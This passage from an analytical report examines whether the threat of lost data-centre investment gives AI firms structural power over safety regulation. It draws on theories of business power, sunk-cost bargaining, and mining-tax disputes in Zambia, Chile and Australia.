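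The point about anticipation is more useful. While a bill is in committee, a firm has to guess what its duties will be, and it may plan for the worst version. Once the law has passed, the firm can work out the cost. A government that delays a safety bill to avoid alarming investors may therefore prolong the period when they are most worried. It would do better to publish the full duties early, fix the starting date and say how it will change the duties later. The comparison with tax is still imperfect, because an owner can avoid a future tax rise by taking money out beforehand, while a developer that cancels a data centre still has to test the models it sells in the country.

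### Is the influence really automatic?

Business often loses political fights, which conflicts with a theory that gives it a veto. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, writes that earlier scholars struggled to explain these defeats, and proposes treating structural power as a set of mutual dependencies. Governments need investment, and firms need access to markets that governments regulate. This dependence helps some companies and not others, and lets some governments play companies off against each other. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, adds that structural power need not operate automatically or determine the outcome. The paper's main example is the relationship between large banks and the American government.

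*Structural Power without the Structure* (Kalaitzake, 2022) groups Culpepper with other political scientists who hold this newer view, including Cornelia Woll, Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor. Woll argues that a structural advantage depends partly on perceptions and that someone has to use it in negotiations. Bell and Hindmoor, who also studied the Australian mining tax, argue that a threat to disinvest works only if officials believe the investment is valuable and the threat is credible. On this view, structural power varies with the country, the firm's strategy and what officials believe.

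The newer view explains more of what happens in open disputes, but it makes structural power harder to distinguish from lobbying. If firms have to use their advantage in negotiations and persuade officials that the threat is real, they do much of this through meetings, reports and newspaper articles. The distinction is still somewhat useful, because two firms with equally good lobbyists can control very different amounts of investment.

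Kalaitzake accepts that beliefs sometimes matter but denies that they always do. Officials may or may not expect capital flight, and it may or may not happen, which gives four possible outcomes. Kalaitzake assumes for simplicity that officials who expect flight make concessions and others do not.

| | Capital leaves | Capital stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials expect flight and make concessions** | "Point of no return": Greece, late 2009 to early 2012 | "Self-inflicted wound": spending cuts in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, 2009–10 |
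| **Officials do not expect flight and make no concessions** | "Classic automatic recoil": France under François Mitterrand, 1981 | "Bluff call": British rules on bank capital after the 2008 crash |

Greece adopted spending cuts and economic reforms, yet the interest rate on its ten-year bonds remained between 10 and 35 percent for the next two years. In France, Mitterrand nationalised companies, taxed wealth and raised wages, and investors pulled back. Kalaitzake argues that in cases like these market pressure overrides whatever officials believe. By contrast, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States cut spending while they could borrow at historically low rates, so the cuts came from their governments' own reasoning or ideology. In Britain, the Bank of England developed the case that stricter capital rules would help lending, which officials could use to challenge the banks' threats.

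The Greek case is the most convincing, because the government tried to satisfy investors and still could not get them back. The French case is less clear. Mitterrand's government presumably went ahead because it underestimated investors' reaction, so its beliefs are part of the explanation. Kalaitzake also considers the objection that investors might react differently to the same policy from a conservative government, or from a country with a better record of paying its debts.

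An automatic reaction is less likely with data centres than with government bonds. Many investors hold a country's bonds and can sell them within minutes, whereas only a handful of companies build the largest data centres, and each project takes many months to plan and construct. A minister can discuss a rule with all of these companies before deciding on it, so their influence is likely to involve some negotiation, as the newer view suggests. The slow pace also makes it harder to notice when a government has given up a safety rule needlessly. If a data centre opens three years after the government drops a requirement, nobody can easily tell whether the company would have built it anyway.

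### The options that governments never consider

Kalaitzake defends the older view mainly by arguing that it addresses a different question from studies of open disputes. Those studies explain why a government chose one option from a short list, whereas Lindblom and Block were more interested in how the list became so short. Even fully explaining every vote on financial regulation would reveal almost nothing about the proposals that officials never put forward.

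Lindblom thought business had already won most of what mattered. He wrote that its political fights take place "on the edge of a battlefield most of which they long ago captured". Companies feel besieged because they notice only the disputes that remain. Kalaitzake also cites the political scientist David Vogel, who studied the changing fortunes of business in politics. Vogel admitted in 1983 that work on particular disputes paid too little attention to how political agendas form.

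Kalaitzake supports this with the aftermath of the 2008 crash, when governments everywhere postponed, diluted or abandoned major reforms. Researchers have concentrated on why some countries were stricter with their banks than others, but differences between countries cannot explain something that happened in all of them. Kalaitzake's explanation is a feedback loop. Policies that favour finance persist because they reduce the risk of capital flight, and they preserve an economy that depends on finance enough for capital flight to be dangerous. Officials do not know in advance which policies would trigger capital flight, so they stick to a narrow range of safe options. Balanced-budget rules and 2 percent inflation targets also restrict later governments.

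This argument is hard to prove because an absent policy can have many causes. Regulators in different countries read the same economists, attend the same international conferences and hear from the same lobbyists, so they might produce similar rules without fearing capital flight. Kalaitzake acknowledges that research explaining why something did not happen must meet a high standard. The feedback loop is plausible, but showing that it operates requires evidence that officials considered a stricter policy, or had good reason to, and that worry about investment kept them from pursuing it.

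It is also doubtful whether Lindblom's argument covers AI safety requirements. He was concerned with challenges to private property, private enterprise and the general autonomy of firms. He classed tax rates and the details of regulation as "secondary issues" that business and government always dispute. A duty to test AI models or report incidents looks like a secondary issue, because it doesn't change who owns the company, the chips or the profits. A ban on training the largest models would be closer to the policies Lindblom thought business could keep off the agenda, because it would remove much of the reason to build the largest data centres.

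### Chile's tax reform and how the two kinds of power work together

*Structural power in comparative political economy* (Fairfield, 2015) combines the older view's focus on economic facts with the newer view's focus on beliefs. *Structural Power in Latin America* (Fairfield, 2016) gives a shorter account of her method and the case she used to illustrate it.

Fairfield judges whether the prospect of disinvestment carries weight by looking first at the economy. Investors have more leverage where the private sector is large compared with the state and where they can easily move their capital. She then looks at what policymakers expected from the particular reform. If they did not believe it would give firms a reason to invest less, structural power was weak or irrelevant to the decision, however large the firms were. Policymakers may be wrong, since even expert economists can disagree about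 how a reform will affect investment. Her method therefore shows whether fear of disinvestment could have influenced a decision, but establishing whether the investment would have disappeared requires evidence about the firm's own plans and alternatives.

Fairfield argues that business can shape policy when either its structural or its instrumental power is strong, and that its influence is wider and more consistent when both are. Lobbying and media campaigns can create or increase officials' worries about investment. Companies regularly claim that a reform will hurt investment. Officials often dismiss this as self-serving, but are more likely to believe a company with technical expertise, good access to the media or close relationships in government. Structural power presumably strengthens instrumental power too, since a minister who wants a data centre is more likely to take a call from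 the firm that might build it.

Fairfield's evidence comes from Chile, where business owners in the richest 1 percent received at least 22 percent of national income and paid an average effective tax rate of about 15 percent. The equivalent rate in the United States in 2004 was 24 percent. She writes that business had an implicit veto over tax policy until 2011 and 2012, when students led mass protests that put education and inequality on the national agenda. In 2014 President Michelle Bachelet, who had just taken office, proposed a sweeping tax reform to pay for education and reduce inequality.

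The government then gave way on core parts of the bill, after business leaders had warned that investment would stop and unemployment would rise. By then there was no comparable street movement demanding the reform, and Fairfield thinks this gave business room to win concessions, "thanks in large part to structural power". A student leader complained that if the economy slowed, it would be "because they themselves stop investing".

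Chile offers evidence of two kinds of influence. The concessions in 2014 followed public warnings, so they were not automatic, and lobbying may explain part of them. The earlier veto is closer to what Lindblom and Block described, because politicians were unwilling to propose reform and business had no proposal to defeat. The protests help to show that this veto existed, since politicians proposed a major reform once public pressure had grown, which suggests that something had been holding them back. But the protests also made redistribution more popular, and a president might have proposed the reform for that reason even if nobody had worried about investment.

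The student leader's remark also casts doubt on Lindblom and Block's assumption that voters punish the government when investment falls. Some voters may blame the firms instead, particularly if the firms have announced beforehand that they will stop investing. A government could therefore suffer more political damage if firms withdraw without announcing it.

### The six steps applied to data centres

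Governments need investment, but few need data centres in the way Block meant. A finished data centre employs few people and often brings in little tax, so losing one would rarely threaten a country's revenue or a government's survival. The United States may be an exception, because building data centres has added much to its recent growth.

A single project can matter more to a region than to a country. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates what Lindblom called the privileged position of business with the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a car factory. But a car factory permanently employs thousands of people, far more than a data centre of the same value, so a region has more reason to fear losing it. Officials who badly want a data centre are usually thinking of future industries or national security.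 Those benefits are harder to verify than jobs, so the decision depends more on what officials believe.

Private firms largely decide on the investment, since few governments could match what the largest companies spend. This makes the companies important, but not necessarily powerful. Young (2016), in *The Structural Power of Business as a Causal Hypothesis* (a different Young from the one who wrote on capital strikes), calls a large place in the economy "structural prominence" and reserves "structural power" for cases where researchers can show a plausible effect on policy. The builders also depend on the government for permits and usually for a grid connection, so neither side decides alone.

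For most safety requirements, the weakest step in the argument seems to be the claim that the rule would reduce investment, because the duties mostly fall on whoever sells the model rather than whoever builds the data centre. A rule that applied to the data centre itself, such as a security standard for chips on the site, would be more likely to drive investment away.

Officials may still expect to lose investment. When a firm blames "regulation" in general, as OpenAI did, an economics ministry may assume that this includes safety rules. Ministers who have heard for years that strict rules drive technology companies away may find it obvious that an AI safety law would too. They would then avoid the law because of a mistaken belief, the kind of self-inflicted wound Kalaitzake describes.

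Whether voters would blame a government for losing an investment depends on what they can see. If a firm cancels a data centre that the government has announced, the opposition can easily attack the government for it, but voters won't miss a project that was never proposed. Publicising investments early therefore exposes a government to more blame if they are cancelled. Where residents object to the noise, power lines or water use, a cancellation might even be popular.

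When all the earlier steps in the argument hold, officials can still adopt the rule. They can compensate the builder with a faster grid connection, or decide that preventing serious harm is worth losing a project.

### Finding influence where nobody made a threat

Under Kalaitzake's approach, the shortage of binding rules that Schwab and colleagues found would need to be explained. It may also have causes other than structural power. The technology is new, many governments have few people who understand it, and a country without AI developers of its own may expect others to regulate them. The EU has adopted binding duties even though it also wants more data centres, so wanting investment does not rule such duties out.

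The best evidence would come from inside governments. An impact assessment, cabinet paper or set of comments from a finance ministry might show that officials considered a duty on developers and dropped it because they feared losing data centres. The date would be crucial, because officials who wrote the document before any firm had complained were anticipating a reaction. Records of meetings and correspondence would help rule out a private threat. Interviews with the officials could add detail, although people tend to give respectable reasons for decisions they have already made.

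Studying changes within a country over time would be more informative than comparing countries, because rich countries tend to have both more data centres and more capacity to write laws. A researcher could look for a government that shelved a safety bill when a large project was proposed, then see what it did after the project failed for an unrelated reason, such as a power shortage. If the government revived the bill, fear of losing the project was probably part of the reason for the delay. A failure to revive it would be harder to interpret, because ministers might have started courting another investor.

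Comparing different AI rules within one country would also help. Britain's binding rules on online safety and crime leave out the developers of general-purpose models. This could be because ministers were protecting investment by AI firms, or because voters cared more about online abuse than about the risks of frontier models. A draft of the promised law showing that officials removed a testing duty out of concern for a cloud company's investment, before the company had said anything, would distinguish between these explanations far better than another count of laws that governments have not passed.

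## Sunk costs: how bargaining power shifts once a mine or data centre is built

Officials who fear losing an investment are usually thinking of a project that has not been built, so the firm can still spend the money in another country. Once the firm has paid for a mine or a data centre, much of that money is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover by leaving. It will then accept worse terms to keep the site running.

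### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Once a foreign firm has built a project, bargaining power shifts to the host government. Scholars call this the obsolescing bargain, and the economist Raymond Vernon described it in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004) that the host at first offers generous terms because the firm can choose between several countries or has skills the host lacks. After building, the firm cannot easily withdraw its assets, so the government gains leverage over it. The government may come to think it has a poor deal, especially if the project makes more money than anyone expected and the profits go abroad. Local companies may also learn enough to replace the foreign one. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions or, at the extreme, takes the assets.

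The theory fits the 1970s, when many developing countries nationalised foreign mines and oilfields. It fits manufacturing less well. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, concluded that where technology keeps changing and firms integrate their operations globally, the bargain shifts very slowly, and the firm's power may grow. Eden and colleagues also cite a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, which found that the government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter the market and weaker once they had become part of the local economy.

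### How investors protect themselves

A firm can build in stages, which gives the government a reason to treat the first stage well in order to secure the second. Canada's National Energy Program shows how the prospect of further investment can give an industry leverage even after it has invested heavily. According to a study that Eden and colleagues summarise, foreign oil companies could not move their oilfields but defeated the programme by cancelling new investments, moving their rigs out of the country and enlisting the American government.

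Allies also help a company. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing.

Many investors also ask for a stabilisation clause, a contract term that freezes the law for their project or makes the state pay the cost of later changes. An arbitration clause or an investment treaty can let them take a dispute to an international tribunal instead of the host country's courts. The tribunal normally awards money and leaves the new law in force, so the government can still regulate but may have to compensate the investor.

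When Zambia privatised its copper mines in the late 1990s, it promised each company, largely in secret, not to change the company's tax terms for up to 20 years, according to *The rise and fall of the mining royalty regime in Zambia* (Fjeldstad, Fundanga and Rakner, 2016). *Zambia Selected Issues* (Tsikata, Cui and colleagues, International Monetary Fund, 2015) reports that mining made up about 6.2 percent of the economy from 2000 to 2007, but its royalties and corporate income tax came to less than 0.1 percent of GDP. Low copper prices and heavy investment also held revenue down. The agreements delayed a tax increase, but opposition parties and campaigners attacked them, and by 2008 the government had raised the royalty from 0.6 to 3 percent, well before 20 years had passed.

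Chile debated the same kind of promise in 2026, when President José Antonio Kast's government proposed freezing tax terms for 25 years for investments above $50 million. Reporte Diario's *Acuerdo por invariabilidad tributaria reduce plazos en la Megarreforma* (2026) describes a deal with opposition senators that replaced the flat 25 years with a proportional system. Other senators objected that the clause would harm democracy by stopping future legislators from changing the rules. Libertad y Desarrollo (2026), a Chilean think tank that defends the clause, replied that these senators were confusing the law with the contracts that investors would later sign under it. The senators' worry would be much more serious if a contract froze safety law as well as tax, because nobody knows today which safety rules the AI models of 2040 will need.

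### A worked example

Suppose a data centre costs 10 (4 for the building and grid connection, 6 for the chips) and earns 14 over the chips' life. The firm's next-best site, in another country, costs the same but earns 13. The first country is considering a rule that the firm could avoid by going to the second.

| When the firm decides | Value of the first country | Value of the alternative | Highest rule cost it will bear |
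|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 14 − 10 = 4 | 13 − 10 = 3 | 1 |
| After building | 14 | 13 − 4 − 1 = 8 | 6 |
| When the chips need replacing | 14 − 6 = 8 | 13 − 10 = 3 | 5 |
| When choosing a new site | 14 − 10 = 4 | 13 − 10 = 3 | 1 |

After building, the firm has spent the 10 whatever it does next, so that sum no longer affects its decision. If it stays, it earns 14. If it leaves, it earns 13 in the other country but pays 4 for another building and 1 to move the chips, which leaves 8. It will therefore accept a rule that costs it up to 6. When the chips wear out, it has to buy new ones in either country, and the most it will accept falls to 5 because leaving no longer includes the cost of moving chips. For a new site the limit is 1 again, since nothing the firm has already built would help it there.

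The host therefore has leverage over the existing site but not the next one. Its leverage over an extension is in between. If the firm has already paid for half of the building and grid work the extension needs, extending costs 8 instead of 10, and the firm will accept a rule that costs it up to 3.

A government cannot safely use all of this bargaining power. A firm that had foreseen a rule costing 6 would have expected to lose 2 and would not have built. Even if it had foreseen a rule costing only 2, it would have built in the other country. If the government imposes either rule after the firm has built, other investors will expect the same treatment, and the government may lose projects it never hears about. A host may therefore gain from a stabilisation clause, at least for the terms that matter most to investors.

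The figure of 5 is also somewhat high, because the example counts the whole cost of a building against one set of chips. If a building lasts for two sets, a new one would still have half its life left, worth 2, when the old one wore out, which reduces the figure to 3. The host's bargaining power therefore weakens as the building ages.

### Zambia's royalty and the Lumwana mine

In its October 2014 budget, the Zambian government announced that it would abolish corporate income tax on mining, raise the royalty on open-pit mines from 6 to 20 percent and set the royalty for underground mines at 8 percent. The change was understandable because companies can hide profits more easily than copper output, and only two of the nine major copper mines had consistently paid income tax in recent years. The others had reported losses or very small profits.

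Barrick Gold, the Canadian owner of Zambia's Lumwana open-pit mine, warned in October 2014 that it might suspend operations there. Parliament passed the new mining royalty in December. On 18 December the company announced that it would begin the suspension, saying the royalty left it "no choice". According to Barrick Gold's *Barrick to Suspend Operations at Lumwana Following Passage of New Mining Royalty* (2014), about 4,000 jobs were at stake, and the mine bought close to $400 million a year in goods and services from Zambian suppliers. The company also said it hoped the government would consider another solution.

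On 20 April 2015 Zambia's government announced a 9 percent royalty for both open-pit and underground mines and brought back income tax at 30 percent, with a further tax on high profits. Barrick then decided to keep Lumwana open. Before the new rates took effect on 1 July, the government cut the underground royalty to 6 percent. From June 2016 the royalty on copper varied between 4 and 6 percent, according to PwC's *The mining industry* (2016). Less than a year and a half after the January 2015 increase, therefore, no copper mine paid a higher royalty rate than the 6 percent of 2014.

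Barrick had spent its money at Lumwana years earlier, so under the obsolescing bargain the government should have been in a strong position. Barrick Gold's *First Quarter Report 2015* (2015) helps show whether the company was bluffing, because it covers three months in which the mine ran under the 20 percent royalty. Lumwana produced 66 million pounds of copper, more than in the same months of 2014. (Fjeldstad and colleagues write that the mine "resumed" after the change, but it had not stopped.) The mine's cash cost, which excludes royalties, was $1.89 a pound, and copper sold for an average of $2.64. A 20 percent royalty on that price takes about 53 cents, which leaves roughly 22 cents a pound, compared with about 59 cents under the old rate.

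So the mine could still cover its daily costs, with little left for new equipment. The first-quarter figures may also understate its usual costs, since a company preparing to close a mine spends less on upkeep, and Barrick raised its spending plans once it had decided to stay. On the other hand, the $2.98 a pound cited in the December announcement included depreciation, which spreads out money the company has already spent and so is no reason to close.

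Other evidence suggests that Barrick meant what it said. Before the retreat, it had told shareholders to expect 310 to 340 million pounds of copper from its mines in 2015. Afterwards it raised the forecast to 480 to 520 million, including 250 to 270 million from Lumwana. The earlier forecast therefore seems to have included only 80 or 90 million pounds from Lumwana, about what the mine would produce before closing in the spring. Barrick also wrote down the mine's value by $930 million at the end of 2014, according to CTV News. The mine had disappointed for years, and Mining Weekly's *Barrick posts Q4 loss after multibillion-dollar Zambian asset write-down* reported a much larger write-down and a cancelled expansion well before anyone proposed the royalty.

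The design of the tax made it especially hard on this mine. At the output Barrick expected for 2015, the extra 14 percentage points would have cost roughly $96 million a year, on a mine the company valued at about $1 billion. Abolishing income tax helped little because the mine made hardly any profit. Tsikata and colleagues modelled a cheap and an expensive mine under the old and new systems. The government's share of the project's cash flow fell in every case except an expensive, entirely open-pit mine. First Quantum, another foreign miner in Zambia, kept operating and reported $48 million in higher royalties for the quarter (First Quantum, 2015).

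The government had other reasons to retreat besides Barrick's announcement. In a statement reproduced by Zambia Inquirer (2015), the cabinet blamed the copper price, which had fallen to $5,665 a tonne, about 16 percent below the $6,780 assumed in the budget. But royalty income in the first quarter was 41 percent below target, so the price alone cannot explain the shortfall. Konkola Copper Mines had also announced sharp cuts, and companies had suspended investments in a separate dispute over more than $600 million in tax refunds. Zambia also had a new president, and Fjeldstad and colleagues see a pattern of new Zambian governments attending to mining interests soon after elections.

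Sunk cost probably kept Lumwana running through the winter, but it gave the government only limited leverage. A firm stays as long as staying is worth more than leaving, and at a weak mine that margin can be small however much the firm has spent. Zambia exceeded the margin in one step, with almost no consultation that might have shown how large it was.

### Chile's royalty and the projects that went ahead

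In Chile, mining firms threatened mainly to withhold projects they had not yet built. President Gabriel Boric's government wanted a higher mining royalty to help pay for social programmes. In July 2022 BHP, the world's biggest miner, said it would have to "reevaluate" its plans if the royalty went through, according to Engineering News' *Miner BHP may reconsider investments in Chile if tax hikes go forward*.

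Chile's government had already softened its tax bill by April 2023. *BHP urges Chile gov't to make further concessions on tax bill* (Attwood) reports that BHP wanted further concessions before going ahead with an estimated $10 billion of investment. In its own account of that week's copper conference, BHP (2023) says it was willing to contribute more but that the proposed royalty would make Chile uncompetitive. Its head of operations in the Americas, Ragnar Udd, weakened the threat by telling reporters that expanding Escondida, the world's largest copper mine, was "an obligation".

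The government and the Senate compromised by lowering the ceiling on a large producer's total tax burden from 50 to 46.5 percent, and the lower house approved the bill on 17 May by 101 votes to 24, according to LatinNews' *In brief* (2023). From 2024, large producers would pay 1 percent of their sales and between 8 and 26 percent of their operating margin. Most of the royalty therefore depends on the margin and shrinks when a mine does badly, unlike Zambia's royalty.

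Mining Weekly's *Chile miners, facing higher taxes, seek faster permits, lower energy costs* reports that BHP's chief executive then said the company "will continue to invest". But in June the chief executive of Antofagasta, a Chilean miner, said it was re-evaluating an expansion of its Centinela mine because the royalty affected competitiveness. Antofagasta approved the $4.4 billion expansion on 20 December (*Centinela Second Concentrator Project Approved for Development*, Antofagasta, 2023). According to Cambero's *Chile aims to invest $83bn in mining through 2033, newspaper says*, BHP later announced a $14 billion plan for Chile, more than the sum it had tied to the bill.

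The state copper commission, Cochilco, has also raised its ten-year forecast of mining investment, from $83.2 billion for 2024–2033 to $104.5 billion for 2025–2034. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cochilco (2025) classes only 41 percent of the second sum as "base" projects, its firmest category, and 40 percent as "potential". Demand for copper from the energy transition also gave firms a reason to invest whatever the tax, and part of the spending only replaces output from ageing mines.

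Still, the threatened loss of investment did not happen, even though Chile kept a heavier tax burden than competing countries, whose burden BHP had put at 41 to 44 percent. Nobody can tell whether the firms would have invested under the original 50 percent, so the compromise may have been necessary. But the most prominent projects expanded mines that the firms already owned, where they could use existing pits, roads and staff. In the worked example, too, a firm will accept a heavier burden to extend a site than to build a new one.

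Boric's government won the royalty, but the firms could still bargain, and investors later won some protection. An unnamed mining executive told Mining Weekly that companies with unbuilt projects would go back to the government and ask for "another guarantee". Three years later Kast's tax freeze offered one. *Chile bill targets mining boost, cuts taxes, speeds permits* describes its purpose as shielding large projects from future royalty increases.

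### Which parts of a data centre can move

A data centre is less tied to its location than a mine. Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, write that a fully equipped AI data centre costs between $21 million and $31 million per megawatt, while a shell without chips or servers costs between $8 million and $14 million. They estimate that physical and electrical infrastructure makes up 30 to 50 percent of the total, so the 40 percent in the worked example is realistic.

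| Part | Can the firm take it away? | What this means for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Land, building and cooling | Mostly not, but the owner may sell or re-let them | A hold over the owner, unless there is a ready buyer |
| Grid connection | No | A strong hold if other sites have long queues for power |
| Chips and servers | Yes, if it can put up with the interruption | A weak hold, which fades as the chips age |
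| Computing work | Often, over a network, if there are spare chips elsewhere | Little hold over a customer that rents capacity by the hour |

A mining firm has to go where the ore is. Chile is the world's largest copper producer, and BHP could not have found a copper deposit like Escondida by negotiating with another government. A data centre needs power, land and a good network connection, which many countries can offer, so the best site may be only slightly better than the next. Chile could therefore probably demand more from a mining firm before construction than most host countries can demand from a cloud company.

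Chips also age much faster than mines do. Kohli and colleagues put their average life at about seven years, although some people in the industry think it could be as short as three. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observes that working hardware can become uncompetitive within a few years. Each time the chips need replacing, the firm can put the new ones somewhere else. In the worked example, it will still bear a cost of 5 rather than leave, because it already has the building. But a host that wants up-to-date compute also depends on the firm at that point, since the firm can keep the old chips running and send the new ones abroad. Kobrin's finding about industries with changing technology seems to apply to data centres better than the history of copper does.

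Scarce electricity can strengthen the host's position. Kohli and colleagues report that American power projects built in 2022 had taken five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, compared with less than three in 2008. A firm that moved chips with a five-year life and then waited a year for power would lose a fifth of their earnings. In the example, this would reduce the value of leaving from 8 to 5.4, and the firm would accept a rule costing up to 8.6 before it left. But the same scarcity makes a connected building easy to sell. If the firm could recover the full 4, leaving would be worth 12, and it would accept a rule costing only up to 2. Officials therefore need to know whether the firm has power waiting elsewhere and who would buy the site.

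All of this assumes that the firm developing the models also owns the data centre. A developer that rents its compute has to test its models but may have sunk almost nothing in the country. Its lease or capacity contract can hold it there, because it may owe rent whether or not it uses the site, but only until the contract ends or the developer pays to get out. Kohli and colleagues note that tenants may leave for newer and cheaper buildings instead of renewing. The landlord has a great deal to lose and can't do the testing itself, so it may well lobby for whatever its tenant wants.

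### Why a tax dispute is a limited guide to a safety dispute

Zambia and Chile were arguing with mining firms about money, and the two sides of such a dispute can settle on a figure such as 46.5 percent. But a government that compromises on a safety requirement may end up with a test that misses the danger. Some parts of a safety law, such as its starting date or the size of model it covers, are easier to bargain over, but a concession there can still leave a dangerous model untested.

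The two governments also wanted revenue from the mines. If Lumwana closed, Zambia would lose the royalty as well as the jobs, so a rate high enough to close the mine would raise no revenue from it. By contrast, a duty to test AI models still applies if the country loses a data centre, provided the developer keeps selling there. The government would lose an investment but have less reason to conclude that the rule had failed.

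However, a government's retreat is harder to judge in a safety dispute than in a royalty dispute. Zambia's government could compare its royalty income with the target after three months. A government that drops a testing requirement to keep a data centre sees the benefit at once, but may not discover the harm until there is an accident.

A mining firm avoids a royalty by closing the mine, and in the worked example, the firm could likewise avoid the rule by moving. A testing duty that applies wherever the data centre is costs the same at both sites, so it does not affect the choice between them. The firm would then prefer the first site by 1 even if the rule cost 2, and the host would not need sunk costs to keep it there.

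## Beliefs and public attention: the Australian mining tax and the data-centre backlash

A threat to withhold investment usually works only if officials believe it and the public either sides with the firm or isn't paying attention. In 2010 Australia's mining companies had already invested large sums in mines they could not move, and ministers did not believe a new tax would make them stop investing. The companies still won, because they had convinced enough voters. Within two months the prime minister was out of office and his successor had dropped the tax.

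### How the tax worked

Kevin Rudd's Labor government proposed the Resource Super Profits Tax in May 2010, when Chinese demand had pushed up the prices of coal and many other minerals. According to the Australian Government's *2010‑11 Budget* (2010), the tax would take 40 percent of resource projects' profits from 1 July 2012. The government would also refund 40 percent of eligible project costs and give companies a credit for royalties they paid to the states.

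The tax applied only to profit above an allowance for the money invested in the mine. Mondaq's *The Australian Government outlines brave and controversial initiative* describes the allowance as the interest rate on long-term government bonds, then about 5.5 percent, multiplied by the remaining value of the project's capital. Suppose a mine has A$1 billion of capital and makes A$300 million in a year. The allowance is A$55 million, which leaves A$245 million of "super profit" and a tax of A$98 million. The company then pays ordinary company tax of 30 percent on the remaining A$202 million, or about A$61 million, which brings its total tax to 53 percent of its profit. On each extra dollar of super profit it pays 58 cents, the combined rate given in *Resource Super Profits Tax*, a guide by the law firm JWS.

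Much like the tax on uninvested profits that Przeworski and Wallerstein modelled, such a tax should not, in theory, discourage companies from investing. The government in effect becomes a partner that bears 40 percent of the costs and takes 40 percent of the returns. If a project costs 100 and returns 120, the company pays 60 and receives 72, so it still makes 20 percent.

The miners still had reasonable objections. Mondaq points out that companies pay well over 5.5 percent for their capital, so the tax would probably tax some ordinary profit too. The bond rate makes sense if a company considers the promised refund as safe as a government bond, but the company would then have to trust every later government to pay it.

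Existing mines were a bigger problem. Companies had built them without a partner, and the tax would have recognised that spending only at its value in the company accounts, which in a boom can be far below what a mine is worth. For a mine built before 2010, the proposal resembled Vernon's obsolescing bargain more than a partnership.

### The campaign and the retreat

The industry ran television advertisements warning that the tax would reduce investment, jobs and growth in Australia. Rudd (2020), in *How Mitch Hooke Axed the Mining Tax and Climate Action*, writes that the industry spent A$22.2 million on advertising over six weeks, out of a fund of A$90 million, and that at the peak the advertisements ran about 33 times a day on free-to-air channels. Rudd is not a neutral source, but by his figure the campaign was small relative to the tax. A summary published by Mannkal, a free-market foundation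 in Perth, gives a revenue forecast of A$12 billion for the tax, and the advertising cost less than 0.2 percent of that.

The tax soon lost much of its public support, especially in the two big mining states, Western Australia and Queensland, the latter of which had many marginal seats. *Business politics is usually about attempts to exert influence rather than power* (Bell and Hindmoor, 2024) recounts how Labor then replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard, who watered the tax down. Rudd had already lost support by shelving an emissions trading scheme. Rudd also claims that his colleagues moved against him the day after Andrew Forrest, the chairman of the iron ore company Fortescue, agreed to endorse the tax publicly. If so, Labor gave way just as the mining companies were starting to divide over the tax.

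The government announced the replacement on 2 July 2010. The Australian Government's *Fiscal Impact of Tax Reform* (2010) describes a 30 percent Minerals Resource Rent Tax on iron ore and coal only, alongside a wider version of an existing tax on oil and gas. Companies could write off new investment immediately, but the government would no longer refund deductions they could not use. According to Mannkal, about 2,500 companies would have faced the original tax, yet forecast revenue fell by only A$1.5 billion, to A$10–11 billion.

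That forecast was badly wrong. In its first six months the new tax raised A$126 million, and Rudd says it collected "almost zero revenue". One reason was a concession, described in an Australian parliamentary committee report, that let companies value existing projects at market prices. The owner of a mine with a book value of A$1 billion and a market value of A$5 billion could therefore deduct far more before owing any of the tax. Iron ore and coal prices had also fallen from their peaks. Parliament repealed the tax in September 2014, under Tony Abbott's government.

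Australian mining investment kept rising after 2010 and reached a record in 2012–13, the first year of the weaker replacement tax. It then fell as companies finished large projects and prices dropped. These figures don't show whether the miners' warnings were true, because the government never imposed the original tax. The warnings continued after the concession. *Resource Rents, Taxation, and Political Economy in Australia* (Lloyd, 2012) reports that on 16 May 2012, six weeks before the replacement tax began, BHP Billiton's chairman complained about Australia's taxes and labour laws and threatened to take the company's investment elsewhere.

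### Whose beliefs mattered

In *The Structural Power of Business and the Power of Ideas*, Bell and Hindmoor (2014) argue that the government abandoned the mining tax because ministers came to believe that the industry had persuaded many voters that the tax would jeopardise investment, although the ministers themselves did not think it would.

In Lindblom and Block's account of structural power, officials expect a rule to reduce investment and expect to be blamed for it. The Australian ministers expected to be blamed even though they did not expect investment to fall. A government may therefore give way even when its finance ministry has shown that a firm is bluffing, if the analysis convinces nobody outside the ministry.

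Bell and Hindmoor conclude more generally that business power "is not an objective condition" but depends on beliefs. This seems too strong. Greece could not make its borrowing cheap again by changing what its officials believed. Australian voters' fears also had a material basis, since mining employed people in Queensland and Western Australia, and an industry without mines there could not have run the same campaign.

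Marsh and Lewis (2014), in *The Political Power of Big Business*, largely accept Bell and Hindmoor's narrative of events but object to their theory. They call the treatment of Lindblom "partial" and argue that this makes the explanation of the case partial too. Lindblom wrote about officials' fear of disinvestment, but he also thought that business shapes what citizens want, and that governments hold resources business needs, which they can use if they negotiate competently. On this reading, the mining tax looks much less like a problem for Lindblom, because the companies changed what voters wanted, and a government that owned the minerals failed to use its position or explain its tax.

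In *The Politics of Australia's Mining Tax*, Bell and Hindmoor (2014) replied on both the theory and the case, and they have kept their position since. In their 2024 article, they add that when a conflict escalates, business may have to convince the opposition, the media and the public as well as the government.

The dispute matters for other cases because it bears on whether the advertising created the fear of lost investment or mobilised an existing one. The slump in support in the mining states is consistent with both explanations, but the second seems more likely because it explains why the campaign worked best where the mines were. If advertising can create the fear, any rich firm can use the same tactic. If it can only mobilise an existing fear, the tactic requires an industry that many voters already depend on. Data centres mostly don't meet that condition because they have few permanent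 staff.

### Why small miners joined in

The government had expected support from small exploration companies, because it was offering to share their costs. *The power of hope* (2016), a study based on interviews with 18 people in the industry, finds that it relied on Treasury advice and assumed that small companies would calculate. Instead, industry leaders formed a common front within days. (Rudd claims that many smaller miners supported him, which is hard to square with this.)

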